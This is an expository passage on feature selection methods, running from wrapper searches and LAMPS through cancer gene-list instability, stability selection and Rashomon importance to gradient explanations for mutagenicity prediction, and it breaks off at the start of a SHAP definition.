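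The same feature can also help one learner and hurt another. In the artificial Corral dataset, the target is (A₀ AND A₁) OR (B₀ AND B₁). A fifth feature agrees with the class 75% of the time but adds nothing once the other four are known. C4.5 puts this feature at the top of the tree because it is the best single predictor, and the 32 training examples then split into groups too small for C4.5 to learn the rule. When John and colleagues removed features by backward elimination, C4.5's error fell from 18.8% to 0%. Naive Bayes can't represent the rule, and the fifth feature partly makes up for that. Its error is 9.4% with the feature and 12.5% with only the four that define the target.

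### Results on real data

Kohavi and John tested their wrapper with decision trees and naive Bayes on eight real datasets and six artificial ones. The real datasets had between 8 and 180 features and covered subjects such as breast cancer, heart disease, credit applications and soybean diseases. For comparison, they also selected features with a version of Relief, the filter based on nearest neighbours, dropping every feature it gave a negative weight.

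The table gives error rates on test examples and, in brackets, the number of features kept. Fractions are averages over ten rounds of cross-validation. The tree and naive Bayes results both come from the backward best-first search.

| Dataset and learner | All features | Relief filter | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, C4.5 | 7.3% (180) | 7.3% (178) | 5.6% (12) |
| DNA, naive Bayes | 6.7% (180) | 6.8% (178) | 3.9% (48) |
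| Heart disease, C4.5 | 27.7% (13) | 25.1% (10.5) | 22.1% (5.3) |
| Heart disease, naive Bayes | 17.1% (13) | 17.5% (10.5) | 17.4% (7.9) |
| Diabetes, C4.5 | 28.4% (8) | 35.8% (1.2) | 29.8% (4.8) |
| Diabetes, naive Bayes | 24.1% (8) | 35.4% (1.2) | 24.0% (4.4) |
| Monk1, C4.5 | 24.3% (6) | 11.1% (3) | 11.1% (3) |
| Monk1, naive Bayes | 28.7% (6) | 27.8% (3) | 27.8% (4) |
| Eight real datasets, C4.5 | 13.5% | 14.3% | 12.7% |
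| Eight real datasets, naive Bayes | 12.1% | 13.8% | 11.3% |

On average, the wrapper improved accuracy only slightly on the eight real datasets. It significantly improved C4.5 on two of them, DNA and heart disease, and never made it significantly worse. It significantly improved naive Bayes on three datasets but made it significantly worse on two. The wrapper's clearer benefit was letting C4.5 match or beat its original accuracy with far fewer features. On the DNA data, naive Bayes with 48 features beat all 23 algorithms in an earlier comparison that used the same training and test examples.

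Relief did badly on the real datasets, where it either kept almost every feature, as with DNA, or removed too many, as with diabetes. It did about as well as the wrapper with decision trees on the artificial datasets, where most features were either strongly relevant or irrelevant. Kohavi and John point out that most of the real datasets contained only features that someone had already judged relevant. DNA was the exception, and it is also where the wrapper helped both learners. So these averages may understate how much a wrapper can help with raw measurements.

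### Overfitting by the search

In the two cases where the wrapper made naive Bayes significantly worse, it had chosen subsets that scored well in cross-validation but poorly on the test examples. Cross-validation gives a fair estimate for one subset chosen in advance, but a wrapper compares hundreds or thousands of estimates and keeps the subset with the highest. If the labels of 100 examples were coin flips, a subset's measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The best of 1,000 independent subsets would typically score about 66%, although its true accuracy would be 50%.

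Kohavi and John ran their search on random features with random labels. With 100 examples, the accuracy estimate for the winning subset was 26% too optimistic. A guided search can do worse than the calculation above because it builds on subsets that scored well by chance. They therefore criticise researchers who had reported the winning subset's cross-validation score as its accuracy.

They considered the problem less serious with more data. Of the 70 searches they cite on datasets with more than 250 training examples, ten gave estimates more than two standard deviations too high, and one gave an estimate more than two standard deviations too low. Chance alone would produce three or four such errors. Even a biased estimate can lead to the right subset, since the search uses the estimates only to pick the better subset.

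A more exhaustive search for features does not necessarily produce a better model. Across 20 datasets, Ruggieri found that more exhaustive searches increased overfitting and made the selected subset less stable when the training data changed. On a census dataset with 48,842 people, the best-scoring subset also gave the lowest error on new examples. But on a radar dataset with 351 examples, when the trees had to stop splitting early, using all the features gave the lowest error, greedy backward elimination gave the second lowest, and the best-scoring subset gave the highest.

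### What the chosen subset says

The features a wrapper selects mainly reflect the learner and the number of examples it was trained on. Monk1 has three relevant features, and a tree needs all of them. Naive Bayes has its lowest error, 25%, with jacket colour alone, because it multiplies separate probabilities and can't check whether two shapes match. In Monk2, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six features have a particular value. The wrapper for naive Bayes removed all six, and the error fell from 38.4% to 32.9%. The features still determine the class completely, so the empty subset doesn't show that they are irrelevant to it.

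A feature's presence in the subset is better evidence about its relevance than its absence, but it isn't proof. On the dataset with seven relevant features and three irrelevant ones, the wrapper for naive Bayes kept six relevant features and one irrelevant one. Agreement between different learners is stronger evidence. When Kohavi and John ran the greedy forward search on the DNA data, the tree learner and naive Bayes each selected 11 of the 180 features, nine of them the same. Those nine probably carry information about the DNA, since the two learners work so differently. The other two on each list may help only that learner.

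The subset is also chosen for the dataset as a whole, because the search scores it by overall accuracy. The correct subset for Monk1 includes head shape and body shape, but neither shape affects the class of a robot with a red jacket.

### Minipatch sampling

Selecting features with any learner as a black box has become more popular as black-box models have spread, according to *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025). The newer methods are designed to avoid the weaknesses of the old searches. In *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, Liu and Zheng (2026) object that classical wrappers come with no statistical guarantees. Their method, LAMPS, trains the learner many times on minipatches, which are small random selections of both examples and features, rather than moving from one feature subset to the next.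 It uses the results to decide which features to sample more often.

1. Give every feature the same small chance of entering a minipatch. In most of the experiments, a minipatch had 40% of the examples and about 12% of the features.
2. Train the learner on a large number of minipatches.
3. For each feature, compare the average prediction of all the models with the average prediction of those that didn't have the feature. The rise in error is a form of LOCO importance (leave one covariate out), and it requires no further training. Each example is predicted only by models that didn't train on it.
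4. Raise the sampling chance of features with high importance and lower that of the rest, with a cap of 80%.
5. Repeat for up to five rounds, then select the features whose chance is above 40%.

Liu and Zheng prove that this method selects exactly the right features under certain conditions, including independent features and sufficiently well-trained models. The guarantee also covers a pair of features that matter only through their interaction, but the interaction must be stronger than a single feature's effect would need to be. Such a pair is useful to a model only when both features are in the same minipatch. Each feature has a 12% chance of being in a first-round minipatch, so about 1.4% of those minipatches contain both.

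In simulations with 200 examples and 500 features, ten of them relevant, LAMPS beat several standard methods when the relevant features were correlated with each other. All methods did worse when relevant features were correlated with irrelevant ones, but LAMPS was still among the best.

Liu and Zheng also applied LAMPS to data on 4,088 genes in 71 samples of a bacterium that produces riboflavin (vitamin B₂). It selected three genes, including two with a correlation of 0.978. A classical wrapper would probably keep only one of those two. The lasso, a linear model whose penalty drives weights to zero, selected 41 genes when tuned by cross-validation, including these three. Nobody knows the true list, so the evidence for the three genes is that earlier studies often reported them and that they have plausible roles in the cell.

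LAMPS can keep correlated genes because it caps how often it samples each feature. Even the most important feature is missing from at least 20% of minipatches, where the contribution of its near-copy can be measured. But this also means LAMPS can select a near-copy that is irrelevant. In a simulation with one relevant feature and one noise feature correlated with it, LAMPS eventually rejected the noise feature only when the correlation was 0.7 or less. Selecting two genes correlated at 0.978 therefore doesn't show that both affect riboflavin production.

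The choice of learner still matters. Liu and Zheng simulated a target in which two features mattered only through their product. In many cases, LAMPS found the pair almost every time when it used a learner that can represent interactions. With a learner that only adds up separate effects, it did well when the two features were strongly correlated, because their product then resembles the square of either one. It did less well when they were weakly correlated.

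## Cancer gene lists: different rankings that predict equally well

The riboflavin data have far more genes than samples, which is typical of studies of gene activity. Cancer researchers have worked with such data since the late 1990s, when DNA microarrays let them measure the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. They used feature selection both to build diagnostic tests from a few genes and to discover which genes are involved in the disease. Building tests proved much easier than identifying the genes involved, because many different gene lists predict equally well.

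### A 50-gene predictor for leukaemia

Golub, Slonim and colleagues (1999), in *Molecular Classification of Cancer*, set out to distinguish two kinds of acute leukaemia, lymphoblastic (ALL) and myeloid (AML). The two look similar but need different chemotherapy, and treating one as the other greatly lowers the cure rate. The team measured 6,817 genes in bone marrow samples from each of 38 patients, 27 with ALL and 11 with AML.

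They scored every gene separately with a signal-to-noise filter:

P(g) = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁ + σ₂).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the logarithm of the gene's activity in the two classes, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the corresponding standard deviations. This measure resembles Fisher's criterion, but its sign also shows which class has the higher activity.

With so many genes, some will score well by chance. To find out how many, the team shuffled the class labels 400 times and rescored the genes each time. With the real labels, 709 genes more active in ALL scored above 0.30, compared with a median of 173 with shuffled labels. Genes more active in AML gave a similar result. In total, about 1,100 more genes scored above 0.30 than chance would explain.

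The predictor used 50 genes, the 25 with the highest scores in each direction. For a new sample, each gene's vote is P(g) · (x − b), where x is the gene's activity in that sample and b is the midpoint between the two class averages. The predictor chooses the class with the larger vote total, but gives no answer if the margin, (V_win − V_lose) / (V_win + V_lose), is below 0.3.

The team then tested the predictor on 34 new samples, which included blood samples, samples from children with AML and material from other laboratories. It classified 29 correctly and left five uncertain. Golub and colleagues called the choice of 50 genes somewhat arbitrary. Predictors with 10 to 200 genes also made no errors, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer any list length in that range.

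The predictor also helped with a patient it couldn't classify. Doctors had diagnosed AML, although the patient's cells looked atypical. The vote totals for both leukaemias were extremely low, so the team examined the patient's whole gene profile and found high activity in genes typical of muscle. A chromosome test pointed to a muscle tumour, and the doctors changed the treatment. The 50 genes cast doubt on the original diagnosis, but the team needed this patient's full gene profile to find the right one.

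### The lasso and recursive feature elimination

A filter that scores each gene alone can fill its list with genes that carry the same information. Embedded methods avoid some of this redundancy by choosing genes together while they train a model. One of the best known is the lasso, which fits a linear model by minimising

(1/2n) · Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ · Σ |wᵢ|.

The first term measures the model's squared error on the n training examples. The second penalizes the size of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the lasso moves every ordinary least-squares weight towards zero by λ, and any weight smaller than λ becomes exactly zero. With λ = 0.1, weights of 0.50 and 0.08 become 0.40 and 0. A penalty on the squared weights would shrink both by the same proportion and remove neither. When two genes are near-copies, the lasso often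 keeps one and drops the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice.

Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, chose genes with a linear support vector machine instead. Their method, recursive feature elimination, works like this:

1. Train the support vector machine on all the remaining genes. Its weights depend only on the support vectors, which are the samples closest to the boundary between the classes.
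2. Square the weight of each gene.
3. Remove the gene with the smallest squared weight.
4. Repeat until no genes are left. The last gene removed ranks first.

Guyon and colleagues use a small example to show why the model needs retraining after each removal. Suppose there are five features, two identical copies of x₁ and three of x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are equally useful. The first model gives each copy of x₁ a weight of 1/4 and each copy of x₂ a weight of 1/6. Keeping the top two would keep both copies of x₁ and lose x₂. Recursive elimination instead removes one copy of x₂ and retrains, which gives the four remaining features equal weights. After two more removals, one copy of each is left.

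The method is a form of backward elimination that trains only one model per step, whereas the wrappers described earlier would train one for every remaining gene. Ranking all the genes in the leukaemia data still took about three hours, so Guyon and colleagues removed half of the remaining genes at a time for their main comparison. They used the same 38 training samples and 34 test samples as Golub's team, with 7,129 measurements per sample.

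| Gene selection | Classifier | Genes | Test errors | Samples to reject to avoid all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Support vector machine | 7,129 | 5 | 11 |
| None | Golub's weighted vote | 7,129 | 5 | 22 |
| Golub's filter | Either | 64 | 1 | 6 |
| Recursive elimination | Support vector machine | 8 or 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Recursive elimination | Golub's weighted vote | 64 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of genes mattered more than the choice of classifier. But the table gives the list length that did best on the test samples, so the choice of length depended partly on those samples. With 4 genes the support vector machine made three errors, and with 32 it made one. A difference of one error in 34 is also weak evidence. Guyon and colleagues reported 84% confidence that their genes were better when they compared errors, and 99% when they compared rejected samples.

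For lists of 16 genes or fewer, the two selection methods agreed on at most a quarter of the genes. Guyon and colleagues also observed that their own method often produced a completely different ranking after a slight change in the set of features.

Their second dataset had 2,000 genes measured in 40 colon tumours and 22 samples of normal colon. When they trained on half the samples, both methods ranked a smooth muscle gene first. The normal samples contained a lot of muscle, while the tumours consisted mostly of epithelial cells, so the gene separated the samples by tissue type and probably had little to do with cancer. When they used all 62 samples, the highest-ranked muscle gene fell to rank 41 with recursive elimination but only to rank 5 with Golub's filter.

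Guyon and colleagues then searched the medical literature for the seven genes that recursive elimination ranked highest, and found a plausible connection to colon cancer for each. One of the seven was a gene from *Trypanosoma*, a parasite. They suspected an error until they found a report that people infected with the parasite develop resistance to colon cancer, and suggested that this might lead to a vaccine. They did no experiments to check any of the seven connections. Since a literature search found a connection even for a parasite's gene, the connections it found for the other six are weak evidence that the ranking identified causes of cancer.

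### Choosing genes before cross-validation

Guyon and colleagues reported 100% accuracy on the full colon dataset, using leave-one-out cross-validation. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) showed in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* that such figures are far too optimistic. Guyon and colleagues had chosen the genes using all 62 samples before leaving any out, so every sample they tested had already influenced the choice of genes.

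Ambroise and McLachlan compared this internal cross-validation with an external version that chooses the genes again in every round. They tried it with recursive elimination and with a forward search for Fisher's linear classifier.

| Data and method | Error, genes chosen once on all samples | Error, genes chosen again in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Colon, forward search | 6.5% (3 genes) | about 15% (more than 7 genes) |
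| Leukaemia, forward search | 0% (3 genes) | about 5% |
| Colon with shuffled labels, recursive elimination | about 10% (8 genes), near 0% (128 genes) | 40–45% |

The shuffled labels are the clearest test, because no gene can really predict them. With 62 samples and 2,000 independent random features, the best feature would typically have a correlation of about 0.45 with any set of labels. A method that combines several such features can fit the labels almost perfectly. If the method also used the left-out sample to choose the features, they will tend to fit that sample too.

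Ambroise and McLachlan also split the colon data in half 50 times, each time choosing genes by recursive elimination on one half and testing on the other. The lowest average error was 17.5%, with 26 genes. Selection barely improved accuracy on either dataset, but it could cut the list to about 64 genes without lowering accuracy.

Some of the errors on the colon data may come from wrong labels. Ambroise and McLachlan mention doubts about six samples, and when they deleted these, the bias almost disappeared. When Guyon and colleagues trained on half the data, the support vector machine made three errors with its best eight genes, all on these doubtful samples. Four of the seven support vectors in their final seven-gene model also came from this group. Support vector machines base their weights on borderline samples, which makes them particularly vulnerable to labelling errors, so some of the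 seven genes may rank highly because of mislabelled tissue.

The correct procedure includes gene selection in training. In each round of cross-validation, preferably with ten groups, the researcher chooses the genes from scratch without using the samples set aside for testing. The researcher then runs the same selection on all the samples to get the final list. The cross-validated error estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the selection.

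Golub and colleagues had already done this in 1999, selecting 50 genes again each time they left out a sample. But according to *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* (2006), a fairly large number of publications still contained the mistake four years after the warning.

Filtering genes in advance is less of a problem if the filter doesn't use the target. *Robust Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection With Correlated Structure Using Group Testing* (2026) analyses how 121 lung cancer cell lines respond to the drug trametinib. It starts from 17,736 genes, drops those with little activity in most of the cell lines, and keeps the 1,000 that vary most. Neither step uses the drug responses, so they can't favour genes that match the responses by chance.

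### Lists that change with the patients

A correct error estimate doesn't make the gene list reliable. Ambroise and McLachlan warned that each round of external cross-validation will generally produce a list that shares at most a few genes with the original.

Breast cancer researchers had the same problem on a larger scale. In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes that predicted whether a patient's cancer would spread within five years. Other teams also found predictive lists, but the lists had few genes in common. For example, a list of 456 genes from one study shared only 17 with a list of 231 from the van 't Veer study.

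The studies had used different patients, microarrays and methods. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, tested whether those differences were the cause by reanalysing van 't Veer's data with the original method. The data covered 96 patients and 5,852 genes. Using 77 of the patients, they ranked the genes by their correlation with the outcome, then trained one classifier on genes 1 to 70, another on genes 71 to 140, and so on. Seven of the later groups, including genes 701 to 770, predicted the outcome as well as the top 70. They repeated this with 1,000 random choices of training patients. In more than 70% of the repeats, at least one lower-ranked group did as well as the top 70.

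The top 70 genes also varied with the choice of patients. Any two sets of 77 patients drawn from the same 96 must share at least 58, but their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. To imitate separate studies, Ein-Dor and colleagues drew patients with replacement, and the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes. This is only a rough estimate of the overlap between two real studies. Each sample drawn this way has only about 53 different patients, which makes the ranking noisier, but any two samples still share some patients, which makes the lists more alike.

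The lists are unstable because many genes predict survival almost equally well. Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes whose activity was related to survival, allowing for about 10% false discoveries. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and with 77 patients the sampling error in each was about 0.1. If two genes have true correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 and their errors are independent, the weaker gene will rank higher about 36% of the time.

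More patients would reduce the noise. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, estimated that a typical overlap of 50% would require several thousand. Their calculation applies the transformation

φ(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

to each correlation, which makes the sampling noise approximately 1/√(n − 3) for n patients. That is 0.116 for 77 patients and 0.018 for 3,000.

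Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, disputes the estimate. The calculation assumes that the transformed true correlations follow a normal distribution and that the errors for different genes are independent. Jacobovic proves that these assumptions conflict if the gene data are normally distributed. The assumptions are also inconsistent with sparsity, the common assumption that only a few genes matter. In a simulation, the check that Ein-Dor and colleagues used on their assumptions missed severe violations, and the calculation overestimated the number of patients needed.

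Real data suggest that hundreds of patients are not enough to produce a stable gene list. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* (Kim, 2009) combined eight breast cancer datasets to get 1,372 samples. Gene lists from separate groups of 600 samples overlapped by only 16.56% on average. But with just 300 samples, predictions from different lists already agreed for up to 94.61% of patients.

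### Random genes also predict survival

If so many genes are related to survival, a list chosen at random should also predict it. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested this in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. They first found that three gene sets, which other researchers had linked to laughter after a meal, social defeat in mice and the location of skin cells, were all significantly associated with breast cancer outcome. They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures, which are gene lists meant to predict outcome, with random gene sets of the same size. Of the 47 signatures, 28 were not significantly better predictors than random sets, and 11 were worse than the median random set.

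Venet and colleagues suspected that the random sets were associated with survival because they contained genes related to how fast cells multiply. If there are many such genes, most large random sets will include some. A significant association with survival is then poor evidence for the biological mechanism that a signature is supposed to represent.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013) raises several objections. The associations for the three unrelated sets were weak, with hazard ratios between 1.8 and 2.4, meaning that one group of patients had a bad outcome at about twice the rate of the other. The test also counted an association in either direction, whereas a biological theory usually predicts one direction. Venet's team tested the three sets on only one patient cohort, although a useful signature should work on several. The paper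 describes signatures that a computer optimised on one cohort until the hazard ratio was above 20, but that were useless on others.

These are good reasons to require a direction and independent patients, but they don't explain why 28 published signatures failed to beat random genes. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) argues that most random sets aren't significant if researchers use an empirical p-value. But an empirical p-value compares a gene set with random sets, so most random sets can't be significant. Its argument therefore supports using random genes as the comparison.

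### Stability selection

One response to unstable lists is to keep only the features that a method selects again and again. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, do this by repeating a selection method, such as the lasso, on random halves of the data:

1. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on them and record which features it chooses.
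3. Repeat this many times, usually 100.
4. Keep every feature whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Under certain conditions, the expected number of false selections, E(V), has an upper limit:

E(V) ≤ q² / [(2π − 1) · p],

where p is the number of features and q is the average number selected from each half. For van 't Veer's data, with p = 5,852 and q = 70, a threshold of 0.9 limits the expected number of false selections to about 1.0. A threshold of 0.6 raises the limit to 4.2. The bound is on the number of false selections, whereas methods such as knockoffs control the expected share of the list that is false.

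The bound assumes that the selection method does no worse than guessing. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that it also requires every irrelevant feature to have essentially the same chance of selection. Gene data often break this condition, because an irrelevant gene that is correlated with a relevant one is more likely to be selected than most. In *Variable selection with error control* (2011), Shah and Samworth draw the halves in complementary pairs, so the two halves of a pair share no examples. The bound then holds even with a single pair. They also give guarantees in terms of features that the method rarely selects, which avoids assumptions about which features are truly irrelevant.

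The threshold can also exclude genes that are near-copies of each other. If the lasso picks one of two interchangeable genes at random, it selects each in about 50% of the halves of the data. Both fall below the threshold, although the lasso selected one or the other in almost every half. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) addresses this by counting how often the selection method picks any member of a cluster of correlated features.

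A stable list can also predict poorly. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* describes two filters, based on relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance, whose lists were more stable than random ones but gave less accurate predictions. The filters kept choosing genes with low activity and a few extreme values. An extreme value that lands in one class by chance gives the gene a high score, almost regardless of how the samples are labelled.

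### The range of importance over all good models

Stability selection varies the data but still uses one selection method. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead consider all models of a given kind that predict nearly as well as the best one, and report the smallest and largest importance a feature has among them.

For a single model f, they define the reliance on a feature as

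MR(f) = (error after shuffling the feature) / (ordinary error).

An MR of 1 means the model doesn't depend on the feature. The models whose error is within a chosen margin ε of a good reference model's error form the Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest MR in this set to the highest.

A constructed example shows how much the range can differ from a single model's value. Let x₁ and x₂ be perfect copies with a variance of 1, and let the target be x₁ plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. Consider the models

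ŷ = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂,

with a between 0 and 1. Because the copies are equal, every model makes the same predictions and has a mean squared error of 0.5. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 0.5 + 2a², so

MR = 1 + 4a².

A model with a = 0 doesn't use x₁, so its reliance on x₁ is 1, while a model with a = 1 has a reliance of 5. The range is 1 to 5 for both x₁ and x₂. Shuffling the two features together, so that they remain copies of each other, gives a reliance of 5 for every model. An accurate model can therefore omit either feature, but not both. A ranking from one trained model could put either feature first, or make one of them look useless.

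Fisher, Rudin and Dominici applied the method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to study how far models that predict reoffending rely on race and sex. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that mistakes in analysing variable importance have led to confusion and accusations of racial bias in this field. A range helps when the model that courts use is secret. If even the highest reliance on race is close to 1, no accurate model in the class studied depends much on race, including the secret one if it belongs to that class. If the lowest reliance is 1, an accurate model need not use race, but a particular model still may. In either case, the range for race alone doesn't rule out that a model uses close substitutes for race, since x₂ can completely replace x₁ in the example above.

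The range can change when the data change. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2023) therefore vary both the data and the model in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*. They create new datasets by resampling the original with replacement and find the set of good models for each. For any value k, they calculate the proportion of good models in which a feature's importance is at most k, and average that proportion over the resampled datasets. This gives a distribution of the feature's importance, from which a researcher can calculate an average or an interval. The method works with almost any importance measure.

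In the example with two copies, the distribution would show that x₁ is essential to some models and unused by others, which one number can't express. But the result still depends on which class of models the researcher considers and how much extra error counts as "nearly as good". The method also requires finding all the good models, which is difficult for large, complicated model classes.

### Medical tests and candidate genes

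A follow-up study on 295 tumours confirmed that the 70-gene breast cancer classifier could predict survival, and the list became a commercial test. But *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* (2009) observed that doctors did not yet widely use microarray results in diagnosis or prognosis, partly because the results were inconsistent. Its example is the leukaemia data, from which Golub's team derived a list of 50 genes and Guyon's team a list of 8. *Removing the association of random gene sets and survival time in cancers* (2023) still reports little overlap between published signatures.

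The lists provided candidate causes to test in experiments. Golub and colleagues could not accurately predict which of 15 adults with AML would respond to chemotherapy, but they found that *HOXA9* was the gene most strongly correlated with treatment failure. Other researchers had already shown that high activity of this gene can transform cells in the laboratory and cause leukaemia in animals. Those experiments are much stronger evidence of a role in leukaemia than first place in a ranking based on 15 patients.

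Important genes can also be missing from the top of a list. The genes that Ein-Dor and colleagues found outside the top 70 included the cancer gene *NRAS*, at rank 260, and *IL-6*, which helps tumour cells survive, at rank 502. They advised researchers looking for drug targets to examine every gene related to survival.

Ein-Dor and colleagues also suggested that breast cancer may be a mixture of subgroups, each with its own master genes. A gene that controls the spread of cancer in one subgroup might be irrelevant in the others, so its correlation over all patients would be modest, and it might not rank near the top even in a very large study. Nobody had identified such genes, so this was speculation, but Kim's results fit the idea that subgroups matter. Kim's predictions were more accurate when the analysis included only patients whose tumours had oestrogen receptors than when it included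 everyone.

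## Chemicals that cause mutations: an average and its exception

Epoxides, which are small, reactive rings of one oxygen and two carbon atoms, tend to make the compounds that contain them mutagenic, meaning able to cause mutations in DNA. Steroids are an exception, and one that chemists already know about, unlike the speculative breast cancer subgroups described above. Baehrens and colleagues trained a model to predict mutagenicity and examined whether explanations of its individual predictions would reveal both the rule and the exception.

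The data were results from the Ames test, a standard laboratory test for mutagenicity, for 6,512 compounds. The model's inputs were counts of how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurs in a compound. The model was trained on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested on the other 4,512. The area under the ROC curve was 84%, which means that a randomly chosen mutagenic compound received a higher predicted probability of being mutagenic than a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one 84% of the time.

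The model was a Gaussian process classifier, which compares a new compound x with every training compound xᵢ. It computes a score

f̄(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · exp(−w · ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where the weights αᵢ come from training, and converts the score into a probability p(x), allowing for the uncertainty in the score. The explanation vector for a compound x₀ is the gradient of that probability,

∇p(x₀) = (∂p/∂x₁, ∂p/∂x₂, …, ∂p/∂x₁₄₂), evaluated at x₀.

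A positive entry means a slightly higher count of that substructure would raise the predicted probability of mutagenicity, and a larger entry means a steeper rise. The exponential term shrinks quickly with distance, so the gradient depends mostly on training compounds similar to x₀. The same substructure can therefore have a positive entry for one compound and a negative entry for another.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a chemist can only add a whole epoxide to a molecule, not a fraction of one. The entries are therefore only an approximate guide to what the model would predict if a compound gained a substructure.

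### Ranking substructures by their mean gradient

Chemists had already identified toxicophores, substructures that tend to make a compound mutagenic, and detoxifying substructures that counteract some of them. The 142 features included ten known toxicophores and five detoxifying substructures, but the model's input did not label them as such. Baehrens and colleagues averaged each feature's gradient over the compounds and sorted the features from the most positive average to the most negative.

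Nine of the ten toxicophores came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, compared with about 71.5 for a random ordering. The five detoxifying substructures had a mean rank of 138, and the largest possible mean for five features is 140. The results held on ten other random splits of the data.

The exception was the aromatic nitrosamine group, at rank 81. Very few compounds in the dataset contain it, and too few of those were in the training set for the model to learn its effect. Its middling rank reflects a lack of data and doesn't mean the group is harmless.

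This is better evidence than the literature search for the colon cancer genes, because the lists of toxic and detoxifying substructures existed before the ranking. Baehrens and colleagues are a little generous in concluding that their method could have discovered this knowledge. If the toxicophores had filled the top places, their mean rank would have been about 5. Their actual mean rank was worse, so other substructures must have ranked above some of them, and a chemist without the lists would have had to test those too.

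### Epoxides in steroids

Baehrens and colleagues compared the gradients of steroids, which have a backbone of four fused carbon rings, with those of randomly chosen non-steroids. Among compounds containing an epoxide, almost all the non-steroids had a positive gradient for that feature, while almost all the steroids had a slightly negative one. This agrees with 1983 laboratory findings on steroids.

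They found a similar but less clear difference for another toxicophore, the aliphatic nitrosamine group, which seemed to matter less in steroids than in many other compounds. As far as they knew, nobody had discussed this in the pharmaceutical literature. They did not test it in the laboratory, so it remains a hypothesis based on the model.

The mean gradient can't reveal either exception. Suppose 95% of the compounds have an epoxide gradient of 0.10 and the 5% that are steroids have a gradient of −0.01. The mean is 0.0945, the same as if every compound had a gradient of 0.0945. Epoxides would rank near the top in both cases, but in the first case the ranking would mislead anyone developing a steroid drug.

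Baehrens and colleagues found the exception in the per-example explanations, but they first had to choose steroids as a group to examine.

### Cancellation

The steroids barely changed the average because there were few of them. When opposite effects are equally common, they can cancel completely. Take the model

f = x₁ · x₂,

where x₂ is +1 for half of the examples and −1 for the other half. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, so raising x₁ raises the prediction for half of the examples and lowers it for the rest. The mean gradient is 0, although x₁ affects every prediction. The mean absolute gradient, which ignores the signs, is 1.

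Something similar happens with real flowers. Baehrens and colleagues explained a classifier that separates one iris species, *versicolor*, from two others. *Setosa* flowers have smaller petals than *versicolor*, and *virginica* flowers have larger ones. Larger petals would therefore make a *setosa* flower look more like *versicolor* and a *virginica* flower less like it. Averaging the gradients of those two species would largely cancel the effects of petal size, even though it was the most important feature for both.

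Taking absolute values prevents cancellation but loses other information:

| Gradient of the feature | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for every example | 1 | 1 |
| +1 for half, −1 for the other half | 0 | 1 |
| +10 for one example in ten, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1 |
| 0 for every example | 0 | 0 |

The signed mean can't distinguish a feature with balanced opposite effects from one with no effect. The absolute mean ignores the direction of an effect, so it gives the first three features the same score. It would have put toxic and detoxifying substructures together at the top of the chemists' ranking. Neither average distinguishes a moderate effect in every case from a large effect in a few.

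If x₁ also takes only the values +1 and −1, the product x₁ · x₂ is the XOR problem in a different coding. A filter that scores features one at a time gives both features 0, while the mean absolute gradient gives both 1. But unlike the filter, the gradient requires a model, which must have already learned the interaction.

In *A Scalable Saliency-Based Feature Selection Method with Instance Level Information*, Cancela, Bolón-Canedo and colleagues (2019) use absolute gradients to select features. They train a model, add up each feature's absolute gradients over the examples, drop the features with the lowest totals, and repeat. This resembles recursive feature elimination, with gradients in place of a linear model's weights. They use the gradient of a function designed so that badly misclassified examples contribute almost nothing, rather than the gradient of the prediction. For classification,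 they also rescale the totals within each class before adding them, so a common class can't dominate the ranking.

A gradient can also be zero where a feature matters a lot. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters in a row, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two. Only horizontal position affects the class. The predicted probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero, but a large enough move to either side would change the class. They suggest using second derivatives in such cases, but these don't help where the probability is completely flat.

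### SHAP values

SHAP values avoid the problem of flat regions because they compare predictions with and without knowledge of a feature's value, rather than relying on tiny changes. Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in game theory in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that several existing explanation methods have a common form and proposed SHAP as a single measure for all of them.

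For one example, let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the features in a set S have that example's values and the others vary as they do in the data. If F is the set of all features, the SHAP value of feature i is

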